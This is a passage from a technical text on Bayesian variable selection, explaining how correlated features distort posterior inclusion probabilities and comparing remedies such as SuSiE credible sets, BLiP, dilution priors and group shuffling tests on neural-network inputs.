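A rough calculation suggests why. Each relevant feature had the same coefficient for all four outcomes, so omitting the features has nearly the same effect as enlarging the shared part of the errors. The realistic model can therefore treat most of the signal as shared error. With 40 observations, including both features for every outcome raises its log-likelihood by only about 13. The penalty for the eight extra coefficients is about 24, because the slab treats them as independent and gives little prior probability to nearly equal values across outcomes. With 200 observations, the gain is about 63 and the penalty about 31, so the model includes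 the features. In a separate regression for one outcome, the gain already exceeds the penalty with 40 observations, at about 12 against 5.

Ghosh and Li repeated the experiment on 25 simulated data sets and compared the separate regressions with four methods that allow for correlated errors. With 40 observations, all four estimated the coefficients somewhat inaccurately, and the errors could be large enough to harm predictions. With 200 observations, two of the four no longer had this problem. Ghosh and Li suggest routinely running the simpler model alongside the realistic one, not in place of it, since a large disagreement is a sign that the data contain too little information for the realistic model.

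A surrogate for a network with several outputs, such as one score per class, could have the same problem. Its errors would often be correlated across outputs, because the outputs share hidden layers. Unlike Ghosh and Li, the analyst can usually get more data by running the network again.

### Checking a surrogate against its network

Access to the network makes several of these problems easier to detect. An analyst who suspects overconfidence can draw several fresh batches of queries and compute the PIPs separately for each, instead of resampling old queries. If a feature's PIP is near 1 in some batches and near 0 in others, the surrogate is probably switching between approximations that are about equally good. This can happen when the network computes a term that isn't among the surrogate's candidates, such as x_1², and two other features approximate it equally well.

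In the squaring example, changing x_2 while holding x_1 fixed would reveal the false positive, because the output would stay exactly the same. Fresh batches would not reveal it. Geneticists have no equally direct test for most variants. To measure a surrogate's calibration, an analyst could change each input in turn and count how many of those with PIPs above 0.9 affect the output by more than a chosen amount. Huggins and Miller tested bagging only on regressions and evolutionary trees, so experiments of this kind would be needed to show whether bagging, or a lower learning rate, makes a surrogate's PIPs more accurate.

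## Can the computed probability differ from the true posterior?

The computed probability can differ from the true posterior, often because features are correlated. With more than a few dozen features, software has to estimate PIPs by random sampling or optimisation, and the estimates can be badly wrong even when the statistical model is right.

Suppose two features are exact copies, θ is 0.05, and the evidence for the information they share is overwhelming. The true posterior gives each copy a PIP of 0.51. This is dilution, a property of the posterior, and more computing time will not change it. If the software reports 1.00 for one copy and 0.05 for the other, that is a computational error, because the data can't distinguish the copies. An analyst could easily take this result as evidence for one feature in particular, because it looks more informative than the correct one.

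### Why samplers get stuck

Many samplers add or delete one feature at a time. To replace one copy of a duplicated feature with the other, they must pass through a model with both copies or neither. The model with neither has almost no posterior probability when the evidence is strong, and the model with both is penalized for an unnecessary coefficient.

For example, take 1,000 features that include two near copies, with θ = 0.01 and a g-prior with g = 1,000. If the small differences between the copies don't help predict the outcome, the model with both is about 3,100 times less probable than the model with one. A sampler that picks a feature at random at each step proposes the missing copy once in 1,000 steps and accepts about one in 3,100 of those proposals. Half the time, it then deletes the copy it just added. Switching from one copy to the other therefore takes about 6 million steps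 on average. A much shorter run would give a PIP near 1 to whichever copy entered first and near 0 to the other, although both true PIPs are close to one half.

A swap move exchanges a feature in the model for one outside it in a single step, which avoids the improbable models. *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (Yang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2015) analyses a sampler that uses half its steps for random swaps. With ten features in the model there are 9,900 possible swaps, so this sampler would exchange the two copies about once in 20,000 steps.

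Swaps don't solve every problem. In Huggins and Miller's simulation, the best models contained either features 2 and 3 or features 7 and 8, and no single swap turns one pair into the other. Yang and colleagues also constructed an example in which the posterior concentrates on the correct model but the number of steps their sampler needs grows exponentially with the number of features. In their simulations, the sampler could perform poorly when effects were moderate and features were sufficiently correlated.

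### Experiments with other samplers

Tempering is another way to help a sampler move through improbable models. The version in *Scalable Importance Tempering and Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) is more likely to update an indicator whose current value is improbable given the others. It draws the new value from a flattened distribution, then weights each visited model to correct for the flattening. The method works well when pairs of variables are strongly dependent, as inclusion indicators typically are. It helps much less when a whole block of variables tends to rise and fall together.

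*Fast Bayesian Variable Selection in Binomial and Negative Binomial Regression* (2021) tested this approach on four data sets with between 32 and 4,096 features. In each data set, either of two highly correlated features could fully explain the outcome. Over 100 independent runs, the tempered samplers moved frequently between the two explanations. Another sampler, which adapts its proposals to its running estimates of the PIPs, had a "rich-get-richer" problem. It favored a feature with a high early estimate over its substitute, so runs that gave one feature a high PIP tended to give the other a low one.

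Early estimates can also give a sampler poor starting values. *A Metropolized adaptive subspace algorithm for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* (2021) compared samplers' estimates with exact PIPs on simulated data with 20 features and 60 observations. Its method adapts the probability of proposing each feature. Basing the starting values of these probabilities on the evidence for each feature on its own sped up convergence when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.3, but starting from the prior inclusion probabilities was clearly better at correlations of 0.9 and 0.99.

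The same work compared its adaptive method with a sampler that adds, deletes and swaps features, using 500 or 5,000 features with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours. For the same computing time, the adaptive method was typically between 2 and 670 times as efficient as the other sampler at estimating the largest PIPs, depending on the setting. *Mode jumping MCMC for Bayesian variable selection in GLMM* (2016) reports that a sampler designed to jump between separate peaks of the posterior had smaller PIP errors than simpler samplers when two of 15 features had a correlation of about 0.99.

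Parallel chains can help too. *Evolutionary Stochastic Search for Bayesian model exploration* (2010) runs some chains on flattened versions of the posterior, where they can cross improbable models more easily, and lets chains exchange their current models. *Parallel hierarchical sampling* (Rigat, 2007) compared two multiple-chain methods with a single-chain sampler on 15 features and 180 observations. Giving every pair of features a correlation of 0.8 didn't affect the PIPs estimated by any of the three methods.

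This was a weak test of collinearity. Rigat created the correlation by adding the same doubled random variable to every feature, which raised each feature's variance from 1 to 5. The part of a feature that the other 14 can't predict has a variance of 1.07, compared with 1 for the independent features, so the data were about as informative about each coefficient as they were with independent features.

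Rigat found that, with one of the parallel methods, the estimated PIPs of features with large coefficients fell sharply when at least half of the chains' steps were exchange attempts. The exchange rate doesn't affect the true posterior, so the drop was a computational error.

### Why independent indicators fail for copies

For the two copies with θ = 0.05, no variational approximation with independent indicators can match the posterior.

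| | Exactly one copy | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Independent indicators with the correct PIPs | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Best independent indicators by the usual measure | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The usual measure is the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, the average of log(approximate probability / true probability) over the approximation. It becomes very large if the approximation gives substantial probability to a combination with almost no posterior probability, such as the one that excludes both copies. The best solution makes one copy certain to be included and gives the other its prior probability of 0.05. If the Bayes factor in favour of the feature is a million, the divergence is 0.67 for this solution and 2.7 for independent indicators with the correct PIPs. The starting values and random draws determine which copy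 becomes certain.

The one-sided solution gives the wrong PIP for each copy, but its group inclusion probability of 1 for the pair is correct. Combining the correct PIPs as if the indicators were independent would give only 0.76. An analyst who only needs to know whether the model requires at least one of the copies can therefore use the one-sided solution.

In 2012, Peter Carbonetto and Matthew Stephens reported inaccurate variational PIPs for correlated features. According to Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, Carbonetto and Stephens attributed the problem to the independence assumption and suggested relaxing it.

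Correlation also affects other fast approximations. *Scalable Approximations of Marginal Posteriors in Variable Selection* (van den Boom, Reeves and Dunson, 2015) tested two of them against exact PIPs for 12 features. The errors grew as the correlation between neighbouring features rose from 0 to 0.9, although van den Boom and colleagues judged the estimates still accurate enough to be meaningful. They also note that both methods rely on a normal approximation that fails when a few features are highly collinear with the one of interest.

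### Keeping independent indicators but changing the objective

Mai and colleagues keep the independent indicators but train them with a KL divergence that averages over the true posterior instead of the approximation. They prove that the best independent indicators then have exactly the correct PIPs, however strongly the true indicators depend on one another. Each of the two copies would get a PIP of 0.51.

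The true posterior isn't available to average over, so they use an importance-weighted objective:

1. Draw N sets of indicators from the approximation.
2. Give each set a weight w, its probability jointly with the data divided by its probability under the approximation.
3. Maximise the expected value of log(average of w^(1−α)) / (1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1.

With N = 1, this is the standard objective. With many draws, a set containing neither copy does little harm, because other sets keep the average weight high. Values of α near 1 make training more stable but bring the objective closer to the standard one.

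The next table shows how far the objective falls below its maximum possible value for the two copies, again with a Bayes factor of a million.

| Objective | Correct PIPs (0.51, 0.51) | One-sided PIPs (1.00, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 300 draws, α = 0.86 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 300 draws, α = 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Even with many draws, the computed probability can differ from the true posterior if α stays high. In Mai and colleagues' simulations with 30 features, tuning selected a fixed α of about 0.86, while lowering α gradually during training brought it to about 0.19. The gradual approach improved the PIPs more than the fixed α did.

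They also prove that, if training finds the best possible solution, the largest PIP error goes to zero as N grows and α falls at a suitable rate. The guaranteed convergence is slow, since halving the error bound takes 16 times as many draws.

In the simulations, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8. With 1,000 features and 500 observations, the standard objective gave many inclusion probabilities close to 0 or 1 where a long sampling run gave intermediate values. The importance-weighted versions made these errors much less often and took 10 to 16 seconds, compared with 35 for the standard objective.

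The approximation also overlapped more with the posterior. After weighting, 5,000 draws from the standard approximation were typically equivalent to about 11 independent draws from the posterior, compared with about 230 for one of the gradual versions. This comparison measures the quality of the whole approximation, not the error in each PIP.

An exact check used data on body fat in 251 men, with 13 features and therefore 8,192 models. Across 50 training runs on the same data, all four importance-weighted versions had smaller average PIP errors than the standard objective.

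### A network trained to output PIPs

LinearPFN is a neural network that takes a whole data set as input and outputs a PIP for each feature and each pairwise interaction. It analyses a new data set without sampling or optimisation. *Linear PFN* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) trained it on 2.4 million simulated data sets with known true indicators. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) also trains a network on simulated data to output PIPs.

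The training loss penalises each predicted probability according to whether the effect was in the model that generated the simulated data. If an effect is present in 70% of the simulated data sets that look like the current one, the best prediction is 0.7, which is its exact PIP. Ideal training would therefore give two identical copies of a feature equal PIPs.

Schiekiera and colleagues compared LinearPFN with exact enumeration for up to five features, which gives at most 1,450 models when interactions are included. LinearPFN's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real effect has a higher PIP than a randomly chosen absent one, was only 0.0026 below that of exact enumeration. On 2,299 data sets that combined real features with simulated outcomes, LinearPFN's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed effects and false detections, was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the exact posterior.

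These benchmark data contained few near copies, because cleaning dropped any column that correlated at 0.95 or more with an earlier one. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore included three collinear data sets among seven published ones with real outcomes. These had too many possible models to enumerate, or nearly too many, so the comparison used a long sampling run for all seven.

| Data set | Features | Largest difference in PIP | Same choice at a cutoff of one half |
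|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude survey | 6 | 0.04 | 21 of 21 effects |
| Swiss fertility | 5 | 0.16 | 15 of 15 |
| Prostate cancer | 8 | 0.11 | 36 of 36 |
| Media influence | 5 | 0.04 | 15 of 15 |
| Ozone (collinear) | 9 | 0.21 | 45 of 45 |
| Diabetes (collinear) | 10 | 0.25 | 53 of 55 |
| Body fat (collinear) | 13 | 0.60 | 87 of 91 |

The PIPs from the two methods differed most on the three collinear data sets, but these also had the most features, so collinearity may not be the only cause. Across all seven data sets, the two methods' PIPs had a correlation of 0.97, though a single PIP can be seriously wrong even when the overall correlation is high.

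Schiekiera and colleagues also list dilution as a limitation, but an exact calculation would have the same problem.

### Many peaks in a neural network's posterior

Neural networks add another source of multiple peaks, because reordering the hidden nodes in a layer doesn't change the function. A layer of 100 nodes has about 10^158 possible orderings, too many for a sampler or a variational approximation to cover.

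Missing most of these peaks doesn't distort an input's PIP, because all the arrangements use the same inputs, but it does distort the PIPs of individual weights. Suppose that an input must connect to exactly one of 100 interchangeable nodes. Each of its weights then has a true PIP of 0.01, but independent indicators with those PIPs would leave the input disconnected with probability 0.37. Training with the standard objective would instead tend to push one weight's PIP towards 1 and the rest towards 0, which gives the right PIP for the input but the wrong PIPs for its weights.

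Errors in an input's PIP arise when networks at different peaks use different inputs. In the greenhouse, networks at one peak might use the first thermometer and networks at another might use the second. A single training run could settle on either peak and give the thermometer used there a PIP near 1.

Høyheim and colleagues' linear model with indicators varied between runs in this way, but their input-skip network kept both correlated inputs every time. Repeated runs can therefore also agree on an unnecessary input. These results were yes-or-no selections. Measuring how much input PIPs depend on the random seed would require holding the data, prior and architecture fixed, retraining from many seeds and reporting the range of each PIP.

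### How to check a computed PIP

An analyst should start with several runs from different seeds. If each run is equally likely to reach either of two solutions, five runs will all reach the same one about 6% of the time, and ten runs about 0.2% of the time. Starting the chains from different models also helps. Yang and colleagues started three chains near the empty model and three at the true one, because these tended to be near separate peaks. With real data the true model is unknown, but the analyst could start some chains with one of the correlated features and some with another.

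Yang and colleagues compared the share of variance that the visited models explained. This comparison could miss a chain stuck on one of two interchangeable features, because both features explain almost the same share. Comparing the PIPs themselves would reveal the stuck chain.

For variational methods, the analyst can also compare the final values of the standard objective. The two one-sided solutions for exact copies have equal values, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If one solution's value were higher by log 4 (about 1.4), its peak would have roughly four times the posterior probability of the other. In a large network, incomplete training could easily hide a difference this small.

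Exact enumeration on a small subset of features is a stronger test. The analyst can choose up to about 20 features, including the most correlated ones, and compare the exact PIPs with the approximate ones. Both calculations need to use the same subset, because removing candidates changes the true posterior. Even if the two agree, the approximation may be less accurate on 1,000 features than on 20. This test suits linear models and surrogates, whose marginal likelihoods often have a formula. For a neural network, computing the marginal likelihood for even one choice of inputs requires averaging over all the weights.

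Adding a duplicate feature also works as a test for networks. The analyst copies an important input, gives the copy the same prior and repeats the whole computation. The two exact PIPs must be equal by symmetry, so values such as 1.00 and 0.05 show that the computation is wrong. Equal values can also be wrong. In a linear model with a g-prior and θ = 0.05, both PIPs should be about 0.51 if the evidence is overwhelming, so two values of 1.00 would also indicate an error.

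## Which remedies work for correlated features?

Correlated features can all have low PIPs even when the computation is exact and the model clearly needs one of them. Some remedies report on groups of features instead of single ones. Others change the prior so that a group doesn't gain weight just because it has many members. Both kinds help show which features the data support, but an analyst still has to change a trained network's inputs and watch its outputs to learn which member of a group it uses.

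### Tables of pairs

The simplest remedy is to add a table of joint inclusion probabilities for each pair of features. Such a table is particularly useful to economists, because they can often measure the same theoretical concept in several ways, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* points out. For two features, such as the greenhouse thermometers, the table is enough to show that they are substitutes.

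Pairwise statistics are less informative about larger groups. Suppose the data contain ten exact copies of an essential feature and θ = 0.05, so that each copy has a PIP of 0.12. The probability that the model includes at least one of any two given copies is only 0.24. Their jointness ratio (the probability that both are in, divided by the probability that exactly one is) is 0.03, compared with 0.07 for two unrelated features with the same PIPs. An analyst could easily overlook that difference, and no entry in the table shows that the model is certain to contain at least one of the ten.

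A sampler's output contains this information, since the analyst can count the visited models that include at least one of the ten copies. But the analyst must first choose those ten features to check. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten, so a useful method has to find the groups itself.

### Credible sets from a sum of single effects

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, introduced SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", which reports credible sets. A 95% credible set is a group of features that has at least a 95% probability of containing one or more features with a nonzero coefficient. The aim is to report as many sets as the data support, each as small as possible.

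Suppose that features 1 and 2 are identical, features 3 and 4 are identical, and one feature from each pair affects the outcome. The posterior splits about equally among the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so all four PIPs are about 0.5. The credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} show that the model needs one feature from each pair, which the PIPs alone do not show.

The building block is a regression in which exactly one feature has a nonzero coefficient. Let π_j be the prior probability that this is feature j, and let BF_j be the Bayes factor for the model with feature j alone against the empty model. The posterior probability is

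α_j = π_j BF_j / (π_1 BF_1 + … + π_p BF_p),

which requires only p one-feature regressions. To form a credible set, the analyst sorts the features by α_j and adds them until the total passes 0.95. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.46, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the set contains the first two features.

SuSiE models the outcome as the sum of L such effects plus noise. The fitting procedure works as follows:

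1. Start with all L effects at zero.
2. Choose one effect and subtract the other effects' average predictions from the outcome.
3. Fit the one-feature regressions to what is left, and store the resulting probabilities α_j and coefficients.
4. Do the same for each of the other effects, and keep cycling until the estimates stop changing.
5. Form a credible set for each effect, and discard any set in which some pair of features has an absolute correlation below 0.5.

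Step 5 removes the very large, uninformative sets that appear when L exceeds the number of effects detectable in the data. A feature's PIP is 1 minus the product of (1 − α_j) over the L effects.

Ordinary stepwise selection commits to one feature at each step, whereas SuSiE keeps a probability for every feature and can revise it later. In one simulation with 1,000 genetic variants, two variants had real effects, but a third variant, correlated with both, had the strongest association with the outcome. After one pass, SuSiE had a credible set that contained the third variant but neither of the two with real effects. After ten passes, it had two sets, of 3 and 37 variants, and each contained one of the variants with a real effect.

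The procedure is a variational approximation, but it doesn't favor one copy of a feature over another, as approximations with independent indicators do. It treats the L effects as independent, while the probabilities assigned to features within each effect sum to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that two identical features with equal priors get identical results after every pass. Two copies of an essential feature would each get a PIP of about 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.51 for θ = 0.05.

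Wang and colleagues tested SuSiE on realistic correlations by simulating outcomes for 6,000 data sets, each with 1,000 genetic variants from 574 people. A typical variant had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. The table compares SuSiE with a hierarchical test, which groups the variants into a tree of clusters and tests the clusters from the top down.

| Real effects | Effects found: SuSiE | Effects found: hierarchical | Sets with a real effect: SuSiE | Sets with a real effect: hierarchical | Median set size: SuSiE | Median set size: hierarchical |
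|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 94% | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 67% | 55% | 95% | 96% | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 52% | 39% | 93% | 95% | 6 | 34 |
| 4 | 45% | 29% | 92% | 95% | 6 | 37 |
| 5 | 37% | 24% | 90% | 98% | 7 | 54 |

SuSiE found more of the effects than the hierarchical test and narrowed them down much further, partly because the hierarchical test depends on a tree. If the tree joins variants 2 and 3 first, the test can never report the set {1, 2}, even when the data support exactly that pair. But SuSiE's 95% sets contained a real effect only 90% of the time when there were five effects. They also missed most of the effects, so a feature outside every credible set may still matter.

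The fitting procedure can also get stuck. Wang and colleagues simulated a series whose average changed and soon changed back. Adding either change alone made the fit worse, so the procedure found neither, but it found both when started from the correct answer. Two positively correlated features with opposite effects, like those in Ghosh and Li's simulation, could cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues also found that the procedure had trouble converging when 200 of 1,000 features had effects.

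*From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms*, a review of methods for finding disease genes, notes that the sets can be large where strong correlations extend over a long stretch of DNA. A set of 37 variants may accurately reflect what the data can show, but a laboratory would still have 37 candidates to test.

### Choosing groups under a limit on false discoveries

SuSiE's credible sets depend on its own approximation of the posterior. BLiP, introduced in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (Spector and Janson, 2022), separates the choice of groups from the calculation of the posterior, so it can use group inclusion probabilities from any sampler or approximation.

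The analyst first lists candidate groups, for example by running many clustering algorithms on the features and keeping every cluster. Let p_G be the inclusion probability of group G, and let x_G be 1 if the method reports the group and 0 if not. BLiP maximises

the sum of p_G x_G / (size of G)

under two conditions. No feature may appear in more than one reported group, and the expected share of false groups among those reported must not exceed a limit q. This second condition is the same as requiring the sum of (1 − p_G − q) x_G to be at most zero. Dividing by the group's size rewards precision, so a single feature counts for as much as two groups of two.

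Because the objective and both conditions are linear in x_G, standard software can search a huge number of groups. It first solves an easier version of the problem, in which each x_G can take any value between 0 and 1, and then determines whether the few fractional values should be 0 or 1.

For the greenhouse thermometers, the candidates are each thermometer alone, with a PIP of 0.52, and the pair, with a group inclusion probability of almost 1. If there are no other features, reporting just one thermometer would exceed the limit of q = 0.1, so BLiP reports the pair.

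The answer changes if the data also contain four features with PIPs of 1. Reporting those four and the first thermometer gives an expected false share of 0.48/5, or 0.096, which is within the limit. The first thermometer alone also contributes 0.52 to the objective, slightly more than the 0.50 from the pair. BLiP would report it instead of the pair, despite a 48% chance of being wrong, because the four certain features keep the average error low. With eight certain features, BLiP would report both thermometers as separate discoveries. Spector and Janson also describe a version that requires every reported group to have an inclusion probability of at least 1 − q. That version is safer for anyone who wants to interpret individual groups.

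Spector and Janson simulated 1,000 correlated features and applied BLiP to the output of a spike-and-slab sampler. This combination found more effects, at finer resolution, than any competing method and kept false discoveries within the 10% limit. SuSiE did nearly as well when there were ten real effects, but when there were more, it found far fewer and exceeded the limit. Applying BLiP to SuSiE's output increased the precision-weighted number of discoveries and often reduced the amount by which false discoveries exceeded the limit.

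They then reanalysed data on about 337,000 people and 19 million genetic variants, using a SuSiE model that other researchers had already fitted. BLiP's weighted number of discoveries was 30% to 50% higher for each of four traits, and the extra computation took less than a minute per trait. A separate catalogue of genetic studies corroborated 45% to 65% of the new discoveries, about the same rate as for the original ones.

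The guarantee holds only if the inclusion probabilities are right. BLiP can't correct for a misspecified model, but Spector and Janson suggest pooling several sampling runs with random starting points as a partial defence against poor computation. If half of the runs get stuck on one copy of a feature and half on the other, the pooled PIPs are 0.5 each and the group inclusion probability is still 1.

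### Keeping the K highest PIPs

A remedy that needs less computation keeps the ordinary PIPs but replaces the cutoff of one half. *A Symmetric Random Scan Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Fully Bayesian Variable Selection* (Chung, 2026) selects the K features with the highest PIPs, where K is the average model size under the posterior. This average equals the sum of all the PIPs.

The PIPs of the ten copies, 0.12 each, sum to about 1.2, so K rounds to 1 and the rule keeps one copy. The rule predicts better here than the median probability model, which would keep none, and any of the copies would predict equally well. But because the exact PIPs are tied, sampling error determines which copy the rule keeps, and a reader who saw only that copy would not know that any of the other nine could replace it.

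K also depends on the PIPs of the other features. If the data included 1,000 noise features with PIPs of 0.01 each, they would add 10 to the sum. K would then be 11, so the rule would keep all ten copies and one noise feature.

In Chung's simulations with 100,000 features, the method found every real effect, and more than 76% of the features it selected had real effects. On a set of bacterial gene data, it selected six genes, all of which earlier studies had found by other methods. This agreement is stronger evidence for the correlated group each gene belongs to than for the particular gene, because different methods can select the same member of a group.

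### Dilution priors

The remedies so far change how the analyst reports the posterior, whereas a dilution prior changes the posterior itself by lowering the prior probability of features or models that largely repeat one another. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, suggests basing such a prior on neighbourhoods of similar models, the collinearity within each model, or the distances between models.

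For k exact copies, the adjustment is simple. If the analyst wants the group to have the prior inclusion probability θ that a single feature would have, each copy needs a prior inclusion probability of

1 − (1 − θ)^(1/k).

Each of the k copies has a prior probability of (1 − θ)^(1/k) of being excluded, so the probability that all k are excluded is 1 − θ. With ten copies and θ = 0.5, each copy has a prior inclusion probability of 0.067. The table shows the effect on the group and its members.

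| Ten exact copies | θ = 0.5, ordinary | θ = 0.5, diluted | θ = 0.05, ordinary | θ = 0.05, diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that at least one copy is in | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Group inclusion probability when the Bayes factor is 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| PIP of each copy when the group is certain | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The diluted prior removes the false positive for a useless feature with many copies. It lowers a group inclusion probability of 0.99 to 0.09, the value a single copy would get. With a g-prior, g = 100 and θ = 0.5, it also lowers the group probability for ten near copies of a useless feature from 0.61 to 0.07.

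A dilution prior also lowers the PIP of every copy of a feature that does matter. With θ = 0.5, each copy's PIP falls from 0.50 to 0.13, even though one of them certainly belongs in the model. An analyst who reads only the individual PIPs is therefore worse off with the prior than without it, so the prior needs to be used with a group summary such as a credible set.

SuSiE needs a similar correction. If ten of 20 features are copies of one another and all 20 have equal prior probabilities, the copies receive half of the prior probability for each effect. SuSiE accepts any fixed prior probabilities π_j, so the analyst can instead give 1/11 to each of the ten distinct features and 1/110 to each copy.

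The formula requires the analyst to know which features are copies. With real data, the analyst has to decide whether a correlation of 0.9 is high enough to call two features copies. The adjustment is also wrong if each feature in a group has a separate chance of mattering, as correlated genes might.

### Priors that adapt to the correlation

The g-prior and independent slabs treat correlated features in opposite ways, and neither is always better. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional linear models using an empirical correlation-adaptive prior*, let the data choose between them. In their slab, the covariance of the included coefficients is proportional to

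(X_γᵀX_γ)^λ.

Setting λ = −1 gives the g-prior's correlation pattern, and λ = 0 makes the coefficients independent. A positive λ pulls the coefficients of correlated features towards each other. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, the prior correlation between their coefficients is −0.95 at λ = −1 and 0.95 at λ = 1.

The same λ affects which features enter the model together. Among models of equal size, the prior weight depends on the determinant of X_γᵀX_γ, which is small when the features are collinear. By the prior's formula, a pair with a correlation of 0.95 gets 0.56 times the weight of an uncorrelated pair at λ = −1 and 1.79 times at λ = 1.

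Liu and colleagues illustrate this with five observations of five features, two of which affect the outcome. When neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8, the correct pair had the highest posterior probability if λ was large enough, but λ = −1 favoured a model that omitted one of the two. When the correlation was 0.1, a large positive λ favoured a model with a useless third feature, and a sufficiently negative λ favoured the correct pair.

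So the prior can help when correlated features both matter, but it does little for copies, because all one-feature models get the same prior weight and ten copies of a feature still have ten times the weight of one. The theory also assumes that no small set of features is close to linearly dependent, which rules out copies. Liu and colleagues prove that the posterior estimates the outcome's average at the best possible rate. They point out that this rate doesn't depend on the correlations, so any advantage from adapting to them can only appear in samples of limited size.

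### Priors that fuse neighbouring features

If two features carry the same information, a model could give them one shared coefficient. *Variable Fusion and Selection via a Spike-and-Slab Approach with Nonlocal Priors* (Miyake, Okazaki and Kawano, 2026) replaces the on/off indicator with a three-valued one. A coefficient can be zero, equal to the previous feature's coefficient, or free to take its own value.

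For two features, this gives five models: neither feature, the first alone, the second alone, both with separate coefficients, and both with a shared coefficient. Miyake and colleagues prove that independent indicators can't give all the models equal prior probability, so they let the probabilities for each indicator depend on the value of the one before it.

Miyake and colleagues also replace the usual normal slab with one whose density falls to zero as a coefficient approaches zero or its neighbour's value. A model with an unnecessary coefficient therefore loses probability faster as data accumulate. For an existing slab of this type, the posterior probability of a model with one useless feature shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), where n is the number of observations, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary slabs. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations divides that probability by about 1,000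 instead of 10. Miyake and colleagues show that their slab keeps part of this advantage.

In the greenhouse, the outcome depends on the average of the two readings, so a model with one shared coefficient for both thermometers is correct. With equal prior probabilities for the five models and an ordinary g-prior as the slab, this fused model would have a posterior probability of about 0.57, and each thermometer's PIP would rise from 0.52 to about 0.79. Fusion can thus reduce dilution between features whose effects are equal.

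But the method can fuse only features that are next to each other in a fixed order. This makes sense for wavelengths in a spectrum or positions on a chromosome. A list of house features has no natural order, and two nearly identical features at opposite ends of it would stay separate.

### The limit they share

All of these remedies describe the data and not the network when they are fitted to real outcomes. In the greenhouse example, SuSiE and BLiP would report the pair of thermometers whether the engineer had installed network A, which uses the first thermometer, or network B, which uses the second.

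Applying the same methods to the network's outputs could shrink network A's credible set to the first thermometer alone, if the surrogate describes the network well. Changing the network's inputs directly doesn't depend on a surrogate.

### Groups first, then interventions

Interventions have the opposite limit, since they can't show whether the data support a feature. An analyst can therefore combine them with the group methods as follows:

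1. Fit a spike-and-slab model or SuSiE to the real outcomes, and record the groups with high inclusion probabilities.
2. Sort the remaining features into groups by their correlations, because the network may use features that the data don't support.
3. Shuffle each whole group in the network's input, moving all its members together so that they keep their correlations with one another, and record how much the outputs change.
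4. In every group that affects the outputs, shuffle each member alone, once freely and once conditionally on the other features.
5. Report the group inclusion probability next to the network's reliance on each member.

If step 1 uses the network's outputs instead of outcomes, an inert input gives a baseline for the PIPs.

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are standardised features with a correlation of 0.95. The outcome is their average plus noise with variance 1, and a third feature, x_3, is unrelated to the outcome and the other features. There are 100 observations, and the analyst uses a g-prior with g = 100 and θ = 0.5. If the data match the expected relationship exactly and the noise variance is known, x_1 and x_2 each have a PIP of 0.57, and x_3 has a PIP of 0.09. The probability that at least one of x_1 and x_2 is in the model is almost 1. Stage one therefore groups x_1 with x_2 and leaves x_3 by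 itself.

Now take three networks trained for this task:

- Network D outputs x_1.
- Network E outputs (x_1 + x_2)/2.
- Network F outputs 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.2x_3, having slightly overfitted to x_3.

The table gives the mean squared change in each network's output.

| | Network D | Network E | Network F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x_1 and x_2 together | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| Shuffle x_1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
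| Shuffle x_2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Shuffle x_1 conditionally | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.008 |
| Shuffle x_2 conditionally | 0 | 0.049 | 0.125 |
| Shuffle x_3 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The three networks have similar expected squared errors (1.025, 1.000 and 1.049) and all depend heavily on the group, but they differ completely within it. Network F also relies on x_3 exactly as much as on x_1, as measured by shuffling each freely, although the data strongly support the group containing x_1 and barely support x_3. The analyst would have missed this without step 2.

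The free and conditional versions agree here about which member matters more because the networks are linear. The difference between x_1 and x_2 has a standard deviation of 0.32 in the data and 1.41 after free shuffling, so a flexible network would often have to extrapolate, and the analyst should give more weight to its conditional results. Conditional results shrink as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.999, the result for x_1 in network D would be only 0.004, but it would still be easy to distinguish from zero because a network's output contains no random noise.

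Shuffling the whole group is essential when one member can substitute for another. Suppose a network sounds an alarm if either of two thermometers reads above 30 degrees. Fixing one of them at its average changes almost nothing, because the other still triggers the alarm, but fixing both silences it. Testing them separately would therefore suggest that neither matters. A similar problem arises with large groups. In the network that averages ten thermometers, shuffling one changes the output by only 0.02 on the same scale, but shuffling all ten together changes it by about 2.

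### Which remedies have been tested on neural networks?

Most of the evidence comes from linear models. Wang and colleagues tested SuSiE on linear regressions. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) extends SuSiE to models of the time until an event, such as the onset of a disease, for data in which correlations often exceed 0.99. Chung, Liu and colleagues, and Miyake and colleagues also use linear regression. Their results apply to a network's surrogate only to the extent that the surrogate fits the network.

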